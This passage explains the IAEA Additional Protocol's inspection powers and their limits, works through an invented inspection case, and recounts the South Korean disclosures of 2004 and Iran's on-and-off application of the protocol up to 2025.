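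| Declared locations without nuclear material, such as research laboratories and equipment factories | To resolve a question or inconsistency in the declaration | Look around, measure radiation, take environmental samples, and check production and shipping records | It must make every reasonable effort to satisfy the IAEA by other means, without delay |
| Any other location that the IAEA names | To resolve a question or inconsistency in the declaration | Take environmental samples. They may look around and measure radiation only if the samples leave the question open | It must make every reasonable effort at adjacent locations or by other means, without delay |

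Inspectors may also visit a decommissioned plant to confirm that its owners have removed or disabled the essential equipment.

The IAEA's rights are strongest at nuclear sites, which the government already regulates and where much of Iraq's secret work took place. They are weakest at places the state has never mentioned, and a hidden plant far from any declared site is also the hardest thing to find. At such places, inspectors have to begin by wiping surfaces with a cotton cloth to collect environmental samples.

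Under Article 4, the IAEA may not "mechanistically or systematically" seek to verify the declaration. The text defines neither word, and Rosenthal and colleagues found that some of the negotiating states did not understand the difference between them. They infer that complementary access should not resemble accountancy, in which inspectors work towards a statistical result for every area of every plant. Inspectors cannot, for example, tour all the declared mines each year. They may go to nuclear sites and other places with nuclear material only "on a selective basis". The IAEA's staff choose the places, and the negotiators rejected a proposal that they choose at random.

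IAEA staff also decide whether a question or inconsistency exists, after consulting the state as far as is practical. Brazil wanted access to depend on a "significant" inconsistency. The other negotiators rejected this because any state could then have resisted a visit by arguing that the problem was minor. South Korea proposed that a question used to justify environmental sampling away from places with nuclear material should have to come from the state's own declaration and earlier visits. That would have ruled out newspapers, scientific papers and tips from other governments. The staff objected and nobody supported the proposal, so analysts can use all the information they have.

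### Notice and conduct of a visit

The IAEA normally gives at least 24 hours' written notice, stating its reasons and what inspectors plan to do. When inspectors are already on a nuclear site for an inspection or a design check, they can ask to see any other place on the site with two hours' notice, or less in exceptional circumstances. Under the 1971 model, a request to see inside a locked storeroom at a reactor, for example, would have counted as a special inspection.

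How much the notice period matters depends on what a state wants to hide. A day's warning would have been enough for the convoy that carried off Iraq's enrichment equipment, but it is too short to remove every trace of uranium from a building. That is partly why every row of the table above includes environmental sampling.

Some administrative provisions make short-notice inspections possible. The state must give inspectors multiple-entry visas, valid for at least a year, within a month of a request. Otherwise, a government could turn 24 hours' notice into several weeks by delaying a visa. The state may still reject an individual inspector, but if it does not object within three months, the IAEA can treat the inspector as accepted. Inspectors may also use satellite links to send data to headquarters.

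The IAEA also has deadlines. Within 60 days of a visit, it must tell the state what its inspectors did. It must report the answer to any question within 30 days of finding it, and it gives the state its overall conclusions once a year.

### Protections for the state

A state normally gets a chance to clear up a question before the IAEA requests access. The IAEA can skip this step if delay would defeat the purpose of the visit, for instance if trucks are already leaving the site. Even then, it may not draw a conclusion until the state has had a chance to explain. Article 4 sets no deadline for the state to answer, which helps a government that wants to stall.

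A state can also ask for "managed access" to keep information that could help others build nuclear weapons from spreading, to meet safety or security rules, or to protect commercial secrets. Hosts may cover equipment, switch off computer screens or agree on a route through the building with inspectors. These arrangements may not stop inspectors from doing what is necessary to give "credible assurance" that the place has no undeclared nuclear material or activities. The two sides can still disagree about how much inspectors need to see, and the protocol does not name anyone to settle such a dispute on the spot.

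The state's officials may accompany inspectors but must not delay them. Visits take place during working hours unless the state agrees otherwise. The IAEA must keep what it learns confidential, under rules that the Board approves and periodically reviews. These rules must cover staff contracts and the procedure for handling suspected leaks.

In wide-area sampling, inspectors would collect air, water, soil or vegetation at a set of points across a region to try to detect a nuclear plant whose location they do not know. Several European governments doubted the method's value on a continent where borders are close together, rivers cross them and neighbouring countries run their own nuclear plants. As a further safeguard, Article 9 bars the IAEA from requesting access for this purpose until the Board has approved the method and its procedures. *Additional Protocol*, a guide from the James Martin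 Center for Nonproliferation Studies updated in October 2024, still describes that approval as something the IAEA would need to obtain.

### What stays out of reach

The protocol is not "anytime" inspection, though people sometimes call it "anytime, anywhere", because the IAEA must observe the rules on notice and working hours and let the state explain first. "Anywhere" is closer, since the IAEA can name any location in the country and the model text has no exception for military bases. But the IAEA needs a question to resolve before it can name an undeclared location, and inspectors there can at first only take samples. These powers are far weaker than those inspectors had in Iraq after the war.

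The largest gap is probably weapons design. Article 18 defines the research a state must declare by the stages of the nuclear fuel cycle, such as conversion, enrichment, reactors and reprocessing. The list does not include bomb design, tests of explosive lenses, or theoretical or basic science. A state could leave a weapons development centre like Al Atheer out of its declaration until staff there brought in nuclear material or did some of the listed work. Inspectors could still ask to take samples there if they had a question about the declaration, but they would find no traces of uranium from a team that had worked only with computers and ordinary explosives.

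The protocol also gives inspectors no right to interview people. None of its lists of permitted activities includes interviews, though inspectors relied on interviews in South Africa. Inspectors can ask to speak to a former manager, but the state can refuse.

These limits apply to countries with comprehensive safeguards agreements, which must accept every measure in the model. The nuclear-weapon states chose which measures to accept. According to the James Martin Center, the United States excludes activities of direct national security significance and decides for itself when managed access applies. The British and French protocols apply only to activities with links to non-nuclear-weapon states, while Russia's and China's allow inspectors no physical access. India, which is outside the NPT, agreed to share information about nuclear exports but did not accept complementary access. These protocols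 can help the IAEA understand what other countries are buying and building, but they were not designed to uncover secrets in the countries that signed them.

### An invented case

Suppose a state with a protocol in force has two declared nuclear sites. An IAEA analyst looking at commercial satellite images notices a new workshop 40 km from the nearer site. A heavy power line runs to it, and its roof has more cooling units than a building of that size should need. The state's declaration does not mention the workshop.

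The IAEA needs a question about whether the declaration is correct and complete. An odd building does not raise one by itself, because most workshops have nothing to do with uranium and the state has no duty to list them. The analyst searches trade notices and finds that the firm at this address has advertised for a machine that balances very fast rotors. Centrifuge makers need such machines, but so do several other industries. The IAEA can now ask specifically whether someone is making centrifuge parts, which the state should have declared under Annex I.

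The IAEA asks the government in writing what the workshop does. Three weeks later the government replies that a private firm repairs irrigation pumps there. Irrigation pumps turn far too slowly to explain the advertisement, so the reply makes the inconsistency worse.

The IAEA then requests access. It gives 24 hours' written notice, explains its reasons and says that inspectors will take environmental samples. The government agrees, but asks for managed access. It now explains that the firm has started making turbocharger rotors for a foreign carmaker, and that the alloy and the drawings belong to the customer. The two sides agree that the firm will lock the drawings away and cover the furnace controls, and that the inspectors will choose which benches, drains and air ducts to wipe. If the government had proposed keeping the inspectors out of the machine hall altogether, the IAEA could have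 refused, because samples from the office would not have resolved its question.

The inspectors take each sample in triplicate: one for the IAEA, one for the government, and a spare in case of contamination or a dispute. IAEA staff told the protocol's negotiators that the agency already did this.

The laboratories find only the traces of natural uranium that occur in ordinary dust. This suggests that the site hasn't handled nuclear material, but a factory can make centrifuge rotors without ever having uranium in it. Because the samples haven't settled the question, Article 6 now allows the inspectors to look around. They see squat turbine wheels where a centrifuge maker would have long, thin-walled tubes. With the government's agreement, they also compare the firm's delivery notes with the parts on the shelves. The first answer about pumps was out of date, but nobody had been hiding anything.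 The IAEA informs the government of the result within 30 days and closes the question.

If the samples instead contain particles of uranium enriched to 20%, which neither declared site has ever handled, the government might say that the firm bought second-hand machines abroad. Inspectors can test this by asking for the purchase records and comparing the particles with samples from the seller's plant, if the seller's government cooperates. If the explanation holds, the matter ends there. If it doesn't, the Director General can request a special inspection under the older agreement or take the case to the Board, which has the powers it used against North Korea.

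A refusal of access could take the same route, but the state also has an option short of refusal. The workshop is private, and the government might say that it is unable to make the owner open the door. It must then make every reasonable effort to satisfy the IAEA in another way, perhaps by letting inspectors sample the drain outside or the soil along the fence. Rosenthal and colleagues found that the negotiators had rejected wording that would have excused states on constitutional grounds. A state can still argue about what "unable" means, and inspectors cannot force their way in.

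### From single visits to a judgement about the country

With a protocol in force, the IAEA tries to assess the country as a whole, not only the material in each plant. A "state evaluation group" of IAEA staff collects the country's declarations, inspection results, sample analyses, satellite images, trade data and published research, and checks whether they are consistent with one another.

The group also decides where to look next, using "acquisition path analysis". An acquisition path is a series of steps a state could take to obtain enough material for a bomb. One path might start with spent fuel from a declared reactor and end in a secret reprocessing plant. Another might run from an undeclared mine through a secret conversion plant to secret centrifuges.

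The IAEA began revising the method in 2019, to make the results more consistent from one country to the next, and finalised the new procedure in 2024. The IAEA's *Strengthening the Effectiveness and Improving the Efficiency of Agency Safeguards* (2025) describes how it works:

1. The group assesses the country's nuclear plants, industry and technical knowledge, and works out which paths are open to it.
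2. It estimates how long each path would take. Experts from 13 countries and the European Commission helped to define a model secret plant, with standard times for processing one significant quantity.
3. It classes each path as near term (two years or less), medium term (two to five years) or long term (five years or more).
4. It sets a "coverage goal" for each path. Goals are higher for short paths and for those that involve separated plutonium, highly enriched uranium, enrichment or reprocessing.
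5. It sets a target for detecting each step, then chooses the inspections and other checks that will meet the targets, and how often to carry them out.

The detection targets for the steps on a path combine to give a chance of detection for the whole path. On the spent-fuel route, to use made-up numbers, suppose inspectors have a 50% chance of noticing the removal of the fuel and analysts have a 60% chance of spotting the secret reprocessing plant. If the two chances are independent, the state gets past both checks with a probability of 0.5 × 0.4, or 20%, so the chance of detection is 80%. The IAEA can raise that figure by improving either check, so it can choose whichever is cheaper to improve. Real chances are harder to estimate, especially for secret plants, and they may not be independent, since a government that hides one step well will probably hide the next one well too.

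Inspectors can monitor a declared fuel pond under the older safeguards agreement, but they depend heavily on the protocol to check for undeclared activities. To look for an undeclared reprocessing plant, the IAEA combines the protocol's complementary access with work at headquarters, such as collecting and analysing published information.

By the end of June 2025, the IAEA had applied the revised method to 45 countries. In almost all of them the expected number of field visits stayed the same or fell, and in a few it rose slightly. The IAEA notes that this fits its need to stay within existing resources. An outsider can't easily tell whether the IAEA's analysis showed that the old level of effort was about right or whether its budget had determined the result in advance. The IAEA also reports that the method gives "reproducible" results, meaning that two teams should treat the same country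 alike. That helps answer accusations of bias, but it doesn't show that either team would find a secret plant. The IAEA had already judged the activities of all 45 countries peaceful, and it was still adapting the method for the others.

### The broader conclusion and what a state gains from it

The IAEA calls that favourable judgement the "broader conclusion", meaning that all nuclear material in the country remained in peaceful activities. For a country with only a comprehensive safeguards agreement, the IAEA normally concludes at most that declared nuclear material did. It draws the broader conclusion only where a protocol is in effect and it has found no sign that the state diverted declared material and no sign of undeclared material or activities.

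A country does not receive the conclusion automatically when it has a protocol. At the end of 2018, the IAEA was still evaluating 59 of the 129 countries that had both agreements in effect, according to Hiroshima for Peace's *IAEA Safeguards Applied to the NPT NNWS*. Like the finding in South Africa, the conclusion is not proof. The IAEA must also renew it every year, so a country can lose it if new questions arise.

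A country with the broader conclusion can move to "integrated safeguards", a lighter schedule of routine inspections. For example, inspectors traditionally checked spent reactor fuel every three months, because a state could turn the plutonium in it into bomb parts in one to three months. The state would need a reprocessing plant ready to do this, so if the IAEA is satisfied that no such plant exists, declared or hidden, it can extend the interval to as much as a year. The operator has fewer interruptions, and the IAEA can send its inspectors elsewhere.

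This is the main practical reward the IAEA itself can offer for joining. It also makes the routine inspections depend on the broader conclusion being right. If a state had a hidden reprocessing plant, the longer interval would give it several extra months to use the fuel before anyone counted the rods.

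## South Korea, 2004: undeclared experiments disclosed after ratification

South Korea brought its Additional Protocol into force on 19 February 2004. Six months later the government told the IAEA that scientists at a state laboratory had secretly enriched uranium in 2000, some of it to 77%. By November inspectors had also investigated a plutonium experiment, unreported production of uranium metal and an earlier attempt at enrichment. South Korea was already required to report all of this under the comprehensive safeguards agreement that took effect there in 1975, so the protocol's contribution depends on how much it helped to reveal the breaches.

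### Questions before the protocol

The main record is the IAEA's *Implementation of the NPT Safeguards Agreement in the Republic of Korea* (2004), which Director General Mohamed ElBaradei sent to the Board on 11 November 2004. It describes two lines of inquiry that began well before the protocol applied.

In November 1997 the IAEA found two particles of slightly irradiated depleted uranium, with plutonium, in swipe samples from hot cells at a research reactor in Seoul. (Depleted uranium is left over from enrichment and contains less uranium-235 than natural uranium.) Nothing South Korea had declared could explain the particles. Routine sampling of hot cells was fairly new, so the IAEA was cautious and did not begin consultations until December 1999. South Korea did not acknowledge separating any plutonium. More samples confirmed the finding in October 2003, the IAEA asked for an explanation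 that December, and on 31 March 2004 the government admitted to an experiment in the early 1980s.

The other inquiry concerned lasers. In December 2002 and again in April 2003, the IAEA asked to visit the laser research centre of the Korea Atomic Energy Research Institute (KAERI) in Daejeon. Both requests were for voluntary access, "as a transparency measure", and South Korea refused both. Kerr reports in *IAEA Probes Seoul's Nuclear Program* that a South Korean embassy official later argued that the country had no obligation to agree because it had not yet ratified the protocol. The official was probably right in law, since the IAEA had not demanded a special inspection.

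In March 2004, once the protocol was in force, South Korea let inspectors into the centre but would not let them take environmental samples until it had submitted its expanded declaration. It also said again that its laser enrichment research used no nuclear material. In effect, South Korea used the 180 days it had to prepare the declaration to delay sampling as well.

The 180 days ran out on 17 August. South Korea submitted its declaration on 23 August, according to the IAEA, and admitted that the laser work had involved uranium after all. The government said it had discovered this only in June. Inspectors arrived a week after the declaration and returned in September and November. They took samples, examined records and put seals on the dismantled equipment. They also interviewed some of the scientists, which the protocol did not oblige South Korea to allow.

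### What the scientists had done

| Work | Date | Result | What brought it out |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chemical enrichment | 1979–1981 | A very small amount of uranium at 0.72% uranium-235, barely above the natural level | An IAEA question based on published information; declared in October 2004 |
| Plutonium separation | 1981–1982 | About 0.7 g of plutonium in the irradiated fuel, of which South Korea thought less than 40 mg reached the final solution | Swipe samples from 1997 onwards; admitted in March 2004 |
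| Production of natural uranium metal | 1980s | About 154 kg | Inspections after the August declaration, which had left some of the work out |
| Laser enrichment | 2000, after preparatory tests from 1993 | 200 mg of uranium, enriched to 10.2% on average and up to 77% | The August declaration |

In laser enrichment, operators heat uranium metal into a vapour and shine lasers through it. The lasers are tuned to colours of light that uranium-235 atoms absorb and uranium-238 atoms mostly do not. The uranium-235 atoms lose an electron, and an electric field pulls them onto a collector. The operators therefore need to know how to vaporise the metal and exactly which light the atoms absorb. KAERI's scientists tested evaporation in 1993 and 1994, then studied absorption, and finally separated the isotopes in 2000. The IAEA counted at least ten experiments. Some used depleted uranium that the agency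 had exempted from safeguards, much as Iraq had used exempted uranium for secret research.

The 77% figure caused most of the alarm, but the amounts were tiny. At the average enrichment, 200 mg of uranium contains about 20 mg of uranium-235, less than a millionth of a significant quantity. The experiments still gave the scientists some evidence that their method worked, which was useful because lasers can reach high enrichment in far fewer steps than centrifuges. The IAEA's computer model of the equipment gave enrichment levels consistent with the declared ones.

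The metal for these runs came from phosphate ore, as the uranium at Iraq's Al Qaim plant had. South Korea had dismantled the three laboratories that made the metal in 1994, so IAEA inspectors could verify the 133 kg that remained but could not confirm how much had been made. Samples from another batch, supposedly from a former coal mine, turned out to be depleted uranium, which does not occur naturally.

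For the plutonium experiment, KAERI put five small fuel pins containing 2.5 kg of depleted uranium into the Seoul reactor for 82 days. In April and May 1982, scientists dissolved the pins and ran part of the solution through a basic version of the chemistry that reprocessing plants use. South Korea's inventory report of 31 May 1982 falsely listed all five pins as still in the reactor core. The next year, South Korea falsely reported them to the IAEA as a discarded, unirradiated assembly, so its accounts showed no missing pins.

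South Korea's past made it harder to dismiss the experiments as scientific curiosity. It had run a nuclear weapons programme from 1974 until the United States pressed it to stop in 1976. According to Kerr, the CIA judged in 1978 that South Korea had a limited laser separation programme, based on its purchases of laser systems, but the agency had no evidence of experiments with uranium.

The government maintained that KAERI's president alone had authorised the laser experiments. The Arms Control Association's *IAEA* reported in late 2004 that a diplomat in Vienna doubted this, citing the 14 government scientists involved, the expensive equipment and the earlier attempts to deceive the IAEA. No published evidence establishes who knew about the experiments.

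### How much the protocol did

The protocol deserves little credit for the discovery of the plutonium. *South Korea's Nuclear Mis-Adventures* (Kang, Suzuki and Hayes, 2004) reports that inspectors took the decisive samples more than six years before the protocol came into force, and that KAERI allowed the sampling without being obliged to. The government made its admission six weeks after the protocol took effect, and the prospect of wider access may have hurried it, but South Korea was also facing a second set of positive samples and a direct request to explain them.

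The laser experiments are the best evidence that the protocol works. Olli Heinonen, who later ran the IAEA's inspections, said the agency had doubted South Korea's openness for up to a decade before 2004, but suspicion alone had achieved very little. South Korea had twice refused the IAEA's requests about the laser centre, without apparent consequences. It disclosed the experiments only after the protocol required it to describe the site in writing and let inspectors take samples there.

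Kang and colleagues write that KAERI feared it could not keep the experiments secret once the protocol was in force, and confessed to its ministry in late June 2004. The institute also handed over the declaration for its own site that month, according to So, Lee and colleagues, who worked there. Kang and colleagues wrote within weeks of the disclosure and do not give a source for the institute's fears, but the dates are consistent with their account. KAERI also had good reason to be afraid, because two particles had already revealed an experiment at its old Seoul site 15 years after it took place.

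Kang and colleagues also credit environmental sampling with forcing the scientists "to the surface". But South Korea had barred inspectors from sampling the laser centre, so KAERI disclosed the laser work because it expected sampling there. That threat was credible because of what the technique could detect, and sampling was hard to avoid under the protocol.

South Korea's wish to look open seems to explain why it joined the Additional Protocol better than why it disclosed the experiments. In a report to other NPT members in the spring of 2004, reproduced by the United Nations, it presented itself as the 39th country to bring a protocol into force and urged the rest to follow. Weeks earlier, it had refused to let inspectors take swipe samples at the laser centre. Concern for its reputation had not made it candid in 1999, 2002 or 2003 either. But that concern helped commit South Korea to an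 agreement that later made silence risky, and it probably encouraged the country to cooperate after the disclosure.

If the government really did not know about the experiments, the protocol also helped it learn of them. The ministry had to collect an account from an institute that had misled it for years, and the institute had to either confess or put a false statement into an international declaration.

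Signing the protocol had no such effect. South Korea signed in June 1999, and KAERI began the enrichment runs about seven months later. The disclosure also concerned a well-known nuclear site where the IAEA was already asking about lasers. People running a laboratory at a site unknown to the IAEA would have had much less reason to disclose their work.

The IAEA made the other two discoveries by following up. Its staff found a published reference to the chemical experiment and asked about it, and its inspectors uncovered more of the metal production while tracing the feed material for the laser experiments. They could have done both under the older agreement, but the August declaration gave them a reason to look harder, and by then the government was answering questions.

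### Why the Board made no finding of non-compliance

On 26 November 2004 the Board agreed on a summary by its chair, Ingrid Hall of Canada, instead of voting on a resolution. The summary (IAEA, 2004) called South Korea's failure to report the experiments a "serious concern", but noted that the quantities had not been significant, that nothing suggested the experiments had continued, and that South Korea had cooperated and corrected its reports. It added that the case demonstrated "the utility of the Additional Protocol".

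The wording mattered because the IAEA's Statute requires the Board to report any non-compliance it finds to the UN Security Council. ElBaradei's report listed South Korea's "failures" without calling them non-compliance, and the Board did not call them that either.

Politics also played a part. The Belfer Center's *Proliferation Alert! The IAEA and Non-Compliance Reporting* describes a divided US government. State Department officials responsible for Korea did not want an ally grouped with Iran, especially during talks on North Korea's weapons. John Bolton, the under secretary for arms control, suggested that reporting South Korea could prove that the country was not seeking weapons, but others suspected that he wanted a precedent for Iran. South Korea lobbied hard in Washington, and at the November meeting the US ambassador argued that the violation was not worth reporting. North Korea had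 meanwhile announced that it could not negotiate over its own weapons until the South's experiments had been fully investigated.

Pierre Goldschmidt, who headed the IAEA's safeguards department at the time, criticized the decision in *Exposing Nuclear Non-compliance* (2009) as "an unfortunate precedent motivated at least in part by political considerations". He considered South Korea clearly non-compliant because it had worked with undeclared material over many years and had taken steps that looked like concealment. He accepted that the Board may decline to make a formal finding, but thought it should have made one here. He also argued that a report to the Security Council need not be a punishment. In March 2004 the Board had reported Libya "for information purposes only" while praising its cooperation, and Libya suffered no sanctions as a result. Goldschmidt wanted the Board to do the same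 for South Korea, even five years late.

Writing for the Carnegie Endowment (2004) days before the Board decided, Jonathan Wolfsthal had made a similar case. He argued that a report to the Security Council could show North Korea and Iran that a country that admits violations can resolve them peacefully.

Global Issues' *The Week the IAEA Applied a Nuclear Double Standard* (2009) makes a harsher version of the charge, saying that South Korea got "what amounted to a free pass". In it, David Albright infers from the near-bomb-grade uranium that "someone wanted to develop a capability to make nuclear weapons". The article also alleges that South Korean officials pressed ElBaradei to leave the enrichment out of his report, but he gave the Board both the 10.2% and the 77% figures. The comparison with Iran also needs care because in November 2004 the Board had not yet found Iran in non-compliance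 either.

John Carlson, head of Australia's safeguards office, replied in *Defining Noncompliance* that the Statute requires the Board to use judgement, and that doing so need not be political. If every breach went to the Security Council, he argued, the term "non-compliance" would lose its meaning. He compared South Korea with the five countries the Board had found in non-compliance. It too had produced fissile material without declaring it, but unlike most of them, it showed no weapons purpose or plan to scale up, and it did not obstruct inspectors once the breaches were known.

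Carlson's own tests support a harsher verdict on South Korea than the one he gave. He treats deliberate falsehoods as a sign that a failure to declare was intentional, and thinks the Board should initially presume that intentionally hidden material was not for peaceful use. South Korea misreported the fuel pins in 1983 and was still denying any use of uranium in its laser research in March 2004. The critics seem right that this was non-compliance in the ordinary sense. The Board had good grounds for leniency, but it could have used the Libyan formula to be lenient while still calling South Korea's conduct a breach.

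### The broader conclusion

South Korea's reputation suffered somewhat. In its public statement for 2004, the IAEA counted South Korea, without naming it, among three countries that had failed to report past nuclear activities. The other two were Iran and Libya. The South Korean government dismissed staff, announced four principles of peaceful nuclear use and, in 2006, set up a separate agency for nuclear control, KINAC.

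The IAEA spent more than three years checking before it drew the broader conclusion for 2007, which it announced in June 2008. By then South Korea had a practical interest in a clean record. According to the Arms Control Association's *IAEA South Korean Concerns Resolved*, the country was about to negotiate a new nuclear cooperation agreement with the United States and wanted American support for extracting plutonium and similar elements from spent fuel to make new fuel. South Korea moved to integrated safeguards on 1 July 2008.

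## Iran: inspectors' access granted and withdrawn twice

South Korea disclosed its laser experiments once its protocol had become binding, but Iran has never ratified the protocol it signed on 18 December 2003. Inspectors have therefore had the wider access only while the Iranian government chose to give it. According to the IAEA, Iran applied the protocol provisionally from December 2003 to February 2006, and again from 16 January 2016 to 23 February 2021. Other governments gave Iran something in return each time, and Iran stopped applying the protocol after losing it.

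### The bargain of 2003

In August 2002 an Iranian exile group revealed that Iran was building a large enrichment plant at Natanz. IAEA inspectors spent much of 2003 uncovering nuclear work that Iran had failed to report, and the United States wanted the Board to take the case to the Security Council. That October the foreign ministers of Britain, France and Germany negotiated an alternative in Tehran. Iran agreed to sign a protocol, to follow it before ratification and to suspend enrichment. Iran's main immediate gain was protection from the Security Council, because the three European governments agreed that the Board should settle the matter itself. They also held out easier access to modern technology once Iran had resolved their concerns.

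Inspectors gained the expanded declaration and complementary access. Iran also accepted modified Code 3.1, a stricter rule that requires a state to describe a new plant to the IAEA as soon as it decides to build it (IAEA, *NPT Safeguards Agreement with the Islamic Republic of Iran*, February 2026). This closes the 180-day loophole that had covered Iraq's plant at Ash Sharqat.

The new access came too late for Lavisan-Shian, a site in Tehran where Iran had demolished the buildings before inspectors took samples in 2004. Inspectors also had the right to ask for access to two other places, Varamin and Marivan, but they apparently had no lead to either, and the IAEA did not raise questions about them until 2019.

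The bargain began to fail in August 2005, when Iran resumed converting uranium into feed for enrichment. In September the Board found that Iran had broken its safeguards agreement, and in February 2006 it reported Iran to the Security Council. Within days, Iran stopped applying the protocol. Iran had just lost the main benefit of applying it, and because the protocol was not in force, stopping did not violate any agreement.

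The Security Council ordered Iran to halt some of its nuclear work and imposed a series of sanctions when it refused, as the Arms Control Association's *IAEA Reports Iran to UN Security Council* (2026) recounts. The Council also "called upon" Iran to follow the protocol and ratify it promptly, a weaker verb than the "decided" it used when it ordered Iran to suspend enrichment. Iran neither followed nor ratified the protocol for almost ten years. In 2009 it disclosed a second enrichment plant it had been building inside a mountain at Fordow.

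### What the nuclear deal bought

In 2015 Iran reached a nuclear deal with the United States, Britain, France, Germany, Russia and China. Iran accepted limits on its enrichment and its stock of enriched uranium, and resumed applying the protocol provisionally, in exchange for relief from American, European and UN sanctions. Security Council Resolution 2231, reprinted in the James Martin Center for Nonproliferation Studies' *NPT Briefing Book 2026* (2026), terminated seven earlier resolutions on Iran once the IAEA confirmed that Iran had carried out its first steps. The IAEA confirmed this on 16 January 2016.

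This time inspectors had more access than the protocol provides. They could visit the Natanz enrichment site daily on request, according to the IAEA's *Verification and monitoring in the Islamic Republic of Iran* (2025). They could also monitor the workshops where Iran made and assembled centrifuges, which matters because a secret enrichment plant would need centrifuges too.

The deal did not require Iran to seek ratification of the Additional Protocol until October 2023, when the United States was to seek repeal of the sanctions laws it had until then only waived. Each side left its most permanent concession until late in the deal, and neither made it.

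President Trump withdrew the United States from the deal in May 2018 and restored sanctions, although the IAEA had been reporting that Iran was keeping to the deal's limits. Iran began to exceed those limits a year later, but it kept applying the protocol for almost three years after the American withdrawal. A law passed by its parliament in December 2020 required the government to stop.

The *Communication from the Permanent Mission of the Islamic Republic of Iran* (June 2025) defends that decision on legal grounds. It calls Iran's application of the protocol "voluntary and provisional" and cites paragraphs 26 and 36 of the deal, which allowed Iran to stop performing its commitments if others reimposed sanctions or left a serious complaint unresolved. This is a good argument as far as the protocol goes, because Iran had promised the access as part of an exchange and the United States had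 abandoned its side first. The law's title, "Strategic Action Plan to Remove Sanctions and Protect Iranian Nation's Interests", also shows that parliament saw inspectors' access as a way to put pressure on other governments.

### Uranium at three undeclared places

In 2019 the IAEA asked Iran about possible undeclared material and activities at four places. The IAEA (2025) later explained that it had relied on both the safeguards agreement and the protocol's article on questions and inconsistencies. Inspectors visited Turquzabad, a warehouse district near Tehran, in 2019, and Varamin and Marivan in 2020. They did not return to the fourth place, Lavisan-Shian, because Iran's earlier clean-up had left too little to examine.

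In January 2020 Iran refused both requests for access. It agreed only in late August, after a Board resolution and a trip to Tehran by the IAEA's new Director General, Rafael Grossi. Inspectors still found man-made uranium particles at all three places. These particles could not have come from local rock, because someone had processed the uranium.

The IAEA spent the next five years asking where they came from. In November 2024 the Board requested a full assessment, which the IAEA delivered on 31 May 2025. Grossi said in *IAEA Director General's Introductory Statement to the Board of Governors* that Iran had either not answered or given answers that were not technically credible, and that it had tried to "sanitize" the locations. He concluded that the locations had belonged to "an undeclared structured nuclear programme" that lasted until the early 2000s, and that some of the work had used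 undeclared nuclear material.

The Institute for Science and International Security's *Analysis of the IAEA's Comprehensive Iran NPT Safeguards Report* (2025) describes how the IAEA linked the sites. According to the analysis, work took place at Lavisan-Shian, Marivan and Varamin, and Iran kept leftover material or equipment at Turquzabad from 2009 to 2018. In its communication, Iran responds to these conclusions site by site.

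| Place | What the IAEA concluded or suspected | Iran's explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Lavisan-Shian | Use of a natural uranium metal disc, and production of neutron sources driven by explosives, which can start the chain reaction in a bomb | The city took the land for a road. The IAEA closed the matter in 2004, and its new claims come without documents |
| Varamin | A pilot-scale plant used from 1999 to 2003, whose containers later went to Turquzabad | A site for extracting sodium sulphate, which closed in 2004 because it did not pay |
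| Marivan | Explosives tests, with neutron detectors nearby | A disused mine where staff disposed of faulty munitions. Scrap collectors pulled down an abandoned building |
| Turquzabad | A store for containers from the earlier programme, some of which left intact | Commercial warehouses and a scrap store. Workers dismantled the containers there |

Iran attributes the particles at Turquzabad and Varamin to sabotage, and its security services say they have found clues. Nobody can rule this out from the samples alone, but the saboteurs would have needed uranium consistent with Iran's nuclear history. The IAEA matched particles from Turquzabad to material at the Jabr Ibn Hayan laboratories in Tehran, where it also suspected a gap in Iran's accounts. Iran replies that the laboratory's material was under IAEA seal from 2003, that there was no gap, and that nobody showed it the evidence for the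 match. Some of the uranium at Turquzabad was enriched to up to 18%, and neither Iran nor the IAEA could say where it came from.

Iran has a stronger complaint about the source of the leads. It says most of the case comes from Israel, "a staunch enemy" that has attacked Iran's nuclear sites and killed Iranian scientists. As in North Korea, though, the IAEA also had its own samples. Those samples are weaker evidence for Lavisan-Shian, where the new claims about metal and neutron sources depend much more on documents.

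Iran also argues that the IAEA had already settled the questions about its past nuclear work, and the Board did close its consideration of that work in December 2015, shortly before the nuclear deal took effect. But inspectors found the particles in 2019 and 2020, so the Board could not have considered them. Iran's declarations were still incomplete if undeclared uranium had been at these sites. Grossi told the Board that the IAEA could not tell whether the material was still outside safeguards.

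The visits are good evidence of the protocol's value. Inspectors used it to enter places that Iran had never declared, and they found traces of work that had probably ended at least 16 years earlier. Iran was then applying the protocol provisionally for the second time, and it stopped less than two years later.

### What inspectors lost in 2021

On 23 February 2021, Iran stopped updating its expanded declaration, allowing complementary access and applying modified Code 3.1. It also ended the extra monitoring under the deal that day. The IAEA maintains that Iran had no right to drop modified Code 3.1 unilaterally, because the rule is part of the arrangements under the binding safeguards agreement and any change to them requires both parties' consent. Among countries with significant nuclear activities and a comprehensive agreement, only Iran was not applying the rule by 2026.

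The greatest loss was probably the monitoring of centrifuge production. Inspectors have not seen the workshops since, and Iran later removed all the monitoring equipment installed under the deal, so the IAEA no longer has a continuous record of production. If inspectors regained access, they could count the centrifuges they found, but they would struggle to establish how many Iran had made in the meantime or whether any had gone elsewhere.

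Inspectors kept much of the access that the older safeguards agreement gave them. They continued to visit the declared enrichment plants and measure the uranium there, even as Iran began enriching to 60% in April 2021. No other non-nuclear-weapon state in the NPT has enriched uranium to that level. The IAEA estimated that Iran had 440.9 kg of this uranium on 13 June 2025, of which inspectors had verified 432.9 kg. At 60% enrichment, the stock would contain about 265 kg of uranium-235, or more than ten significant quantities.

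Between 2021 and 2025, the IAEA knew a great deal about the most dangerous material in Iran but much less about the rest of the programme. Iran also made routine work harder by withdrawing its approval of some experienced inspectors. Iran points out that the safeguards agreement gives it this right and that it approved many other inspectors.

### The finding, the attacks and the partial return

On 12 June 2025 the Board found that Iran's failures to cooperate over undeclared material since 2019 amounted to non-compliance with its safeguards agreement. The finding drew heavily on what inspectors found on visits in 2019 and 2020. The same day, Iran told the IAEA about a new enrichment plant at Isfahan and agreed to give inspectors immediate access. Under modified Code 3.1, Iran would have had to describe the plant when it decided to build it.

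Israel attacked Iran the next morning, before the visit could take place. Inspectors have never entered the Isfahan plant, and the IAEA does not know exactly where it is.

| Date | What happened | Effect on inspections |
|---|---|---|
| 13–24 June 2025 | Israel attacked several nuclear sites. The United States bombed three on 22 June | The IAEA stopped work and withdrew its inspectors by the end of the month |
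| 2 July 2025 | Iran's president signed a law suspending cooperation | Iran refused further access for most of the summer |
| Late August 2025 | Iran let inspectors into the Bushehr nuclear power plant | The first inspections since the attacks |
| 9 September 2025 | Iran and the IAEA agreed procedures in Cairo for all declared plants | Ten inspections at undamaged plants in October and November |
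| 20 November 2025 | The Board demanded reports on Iran's uranium, and Iran ended the Cairo agreement | Some visits to undamaged plants continued |
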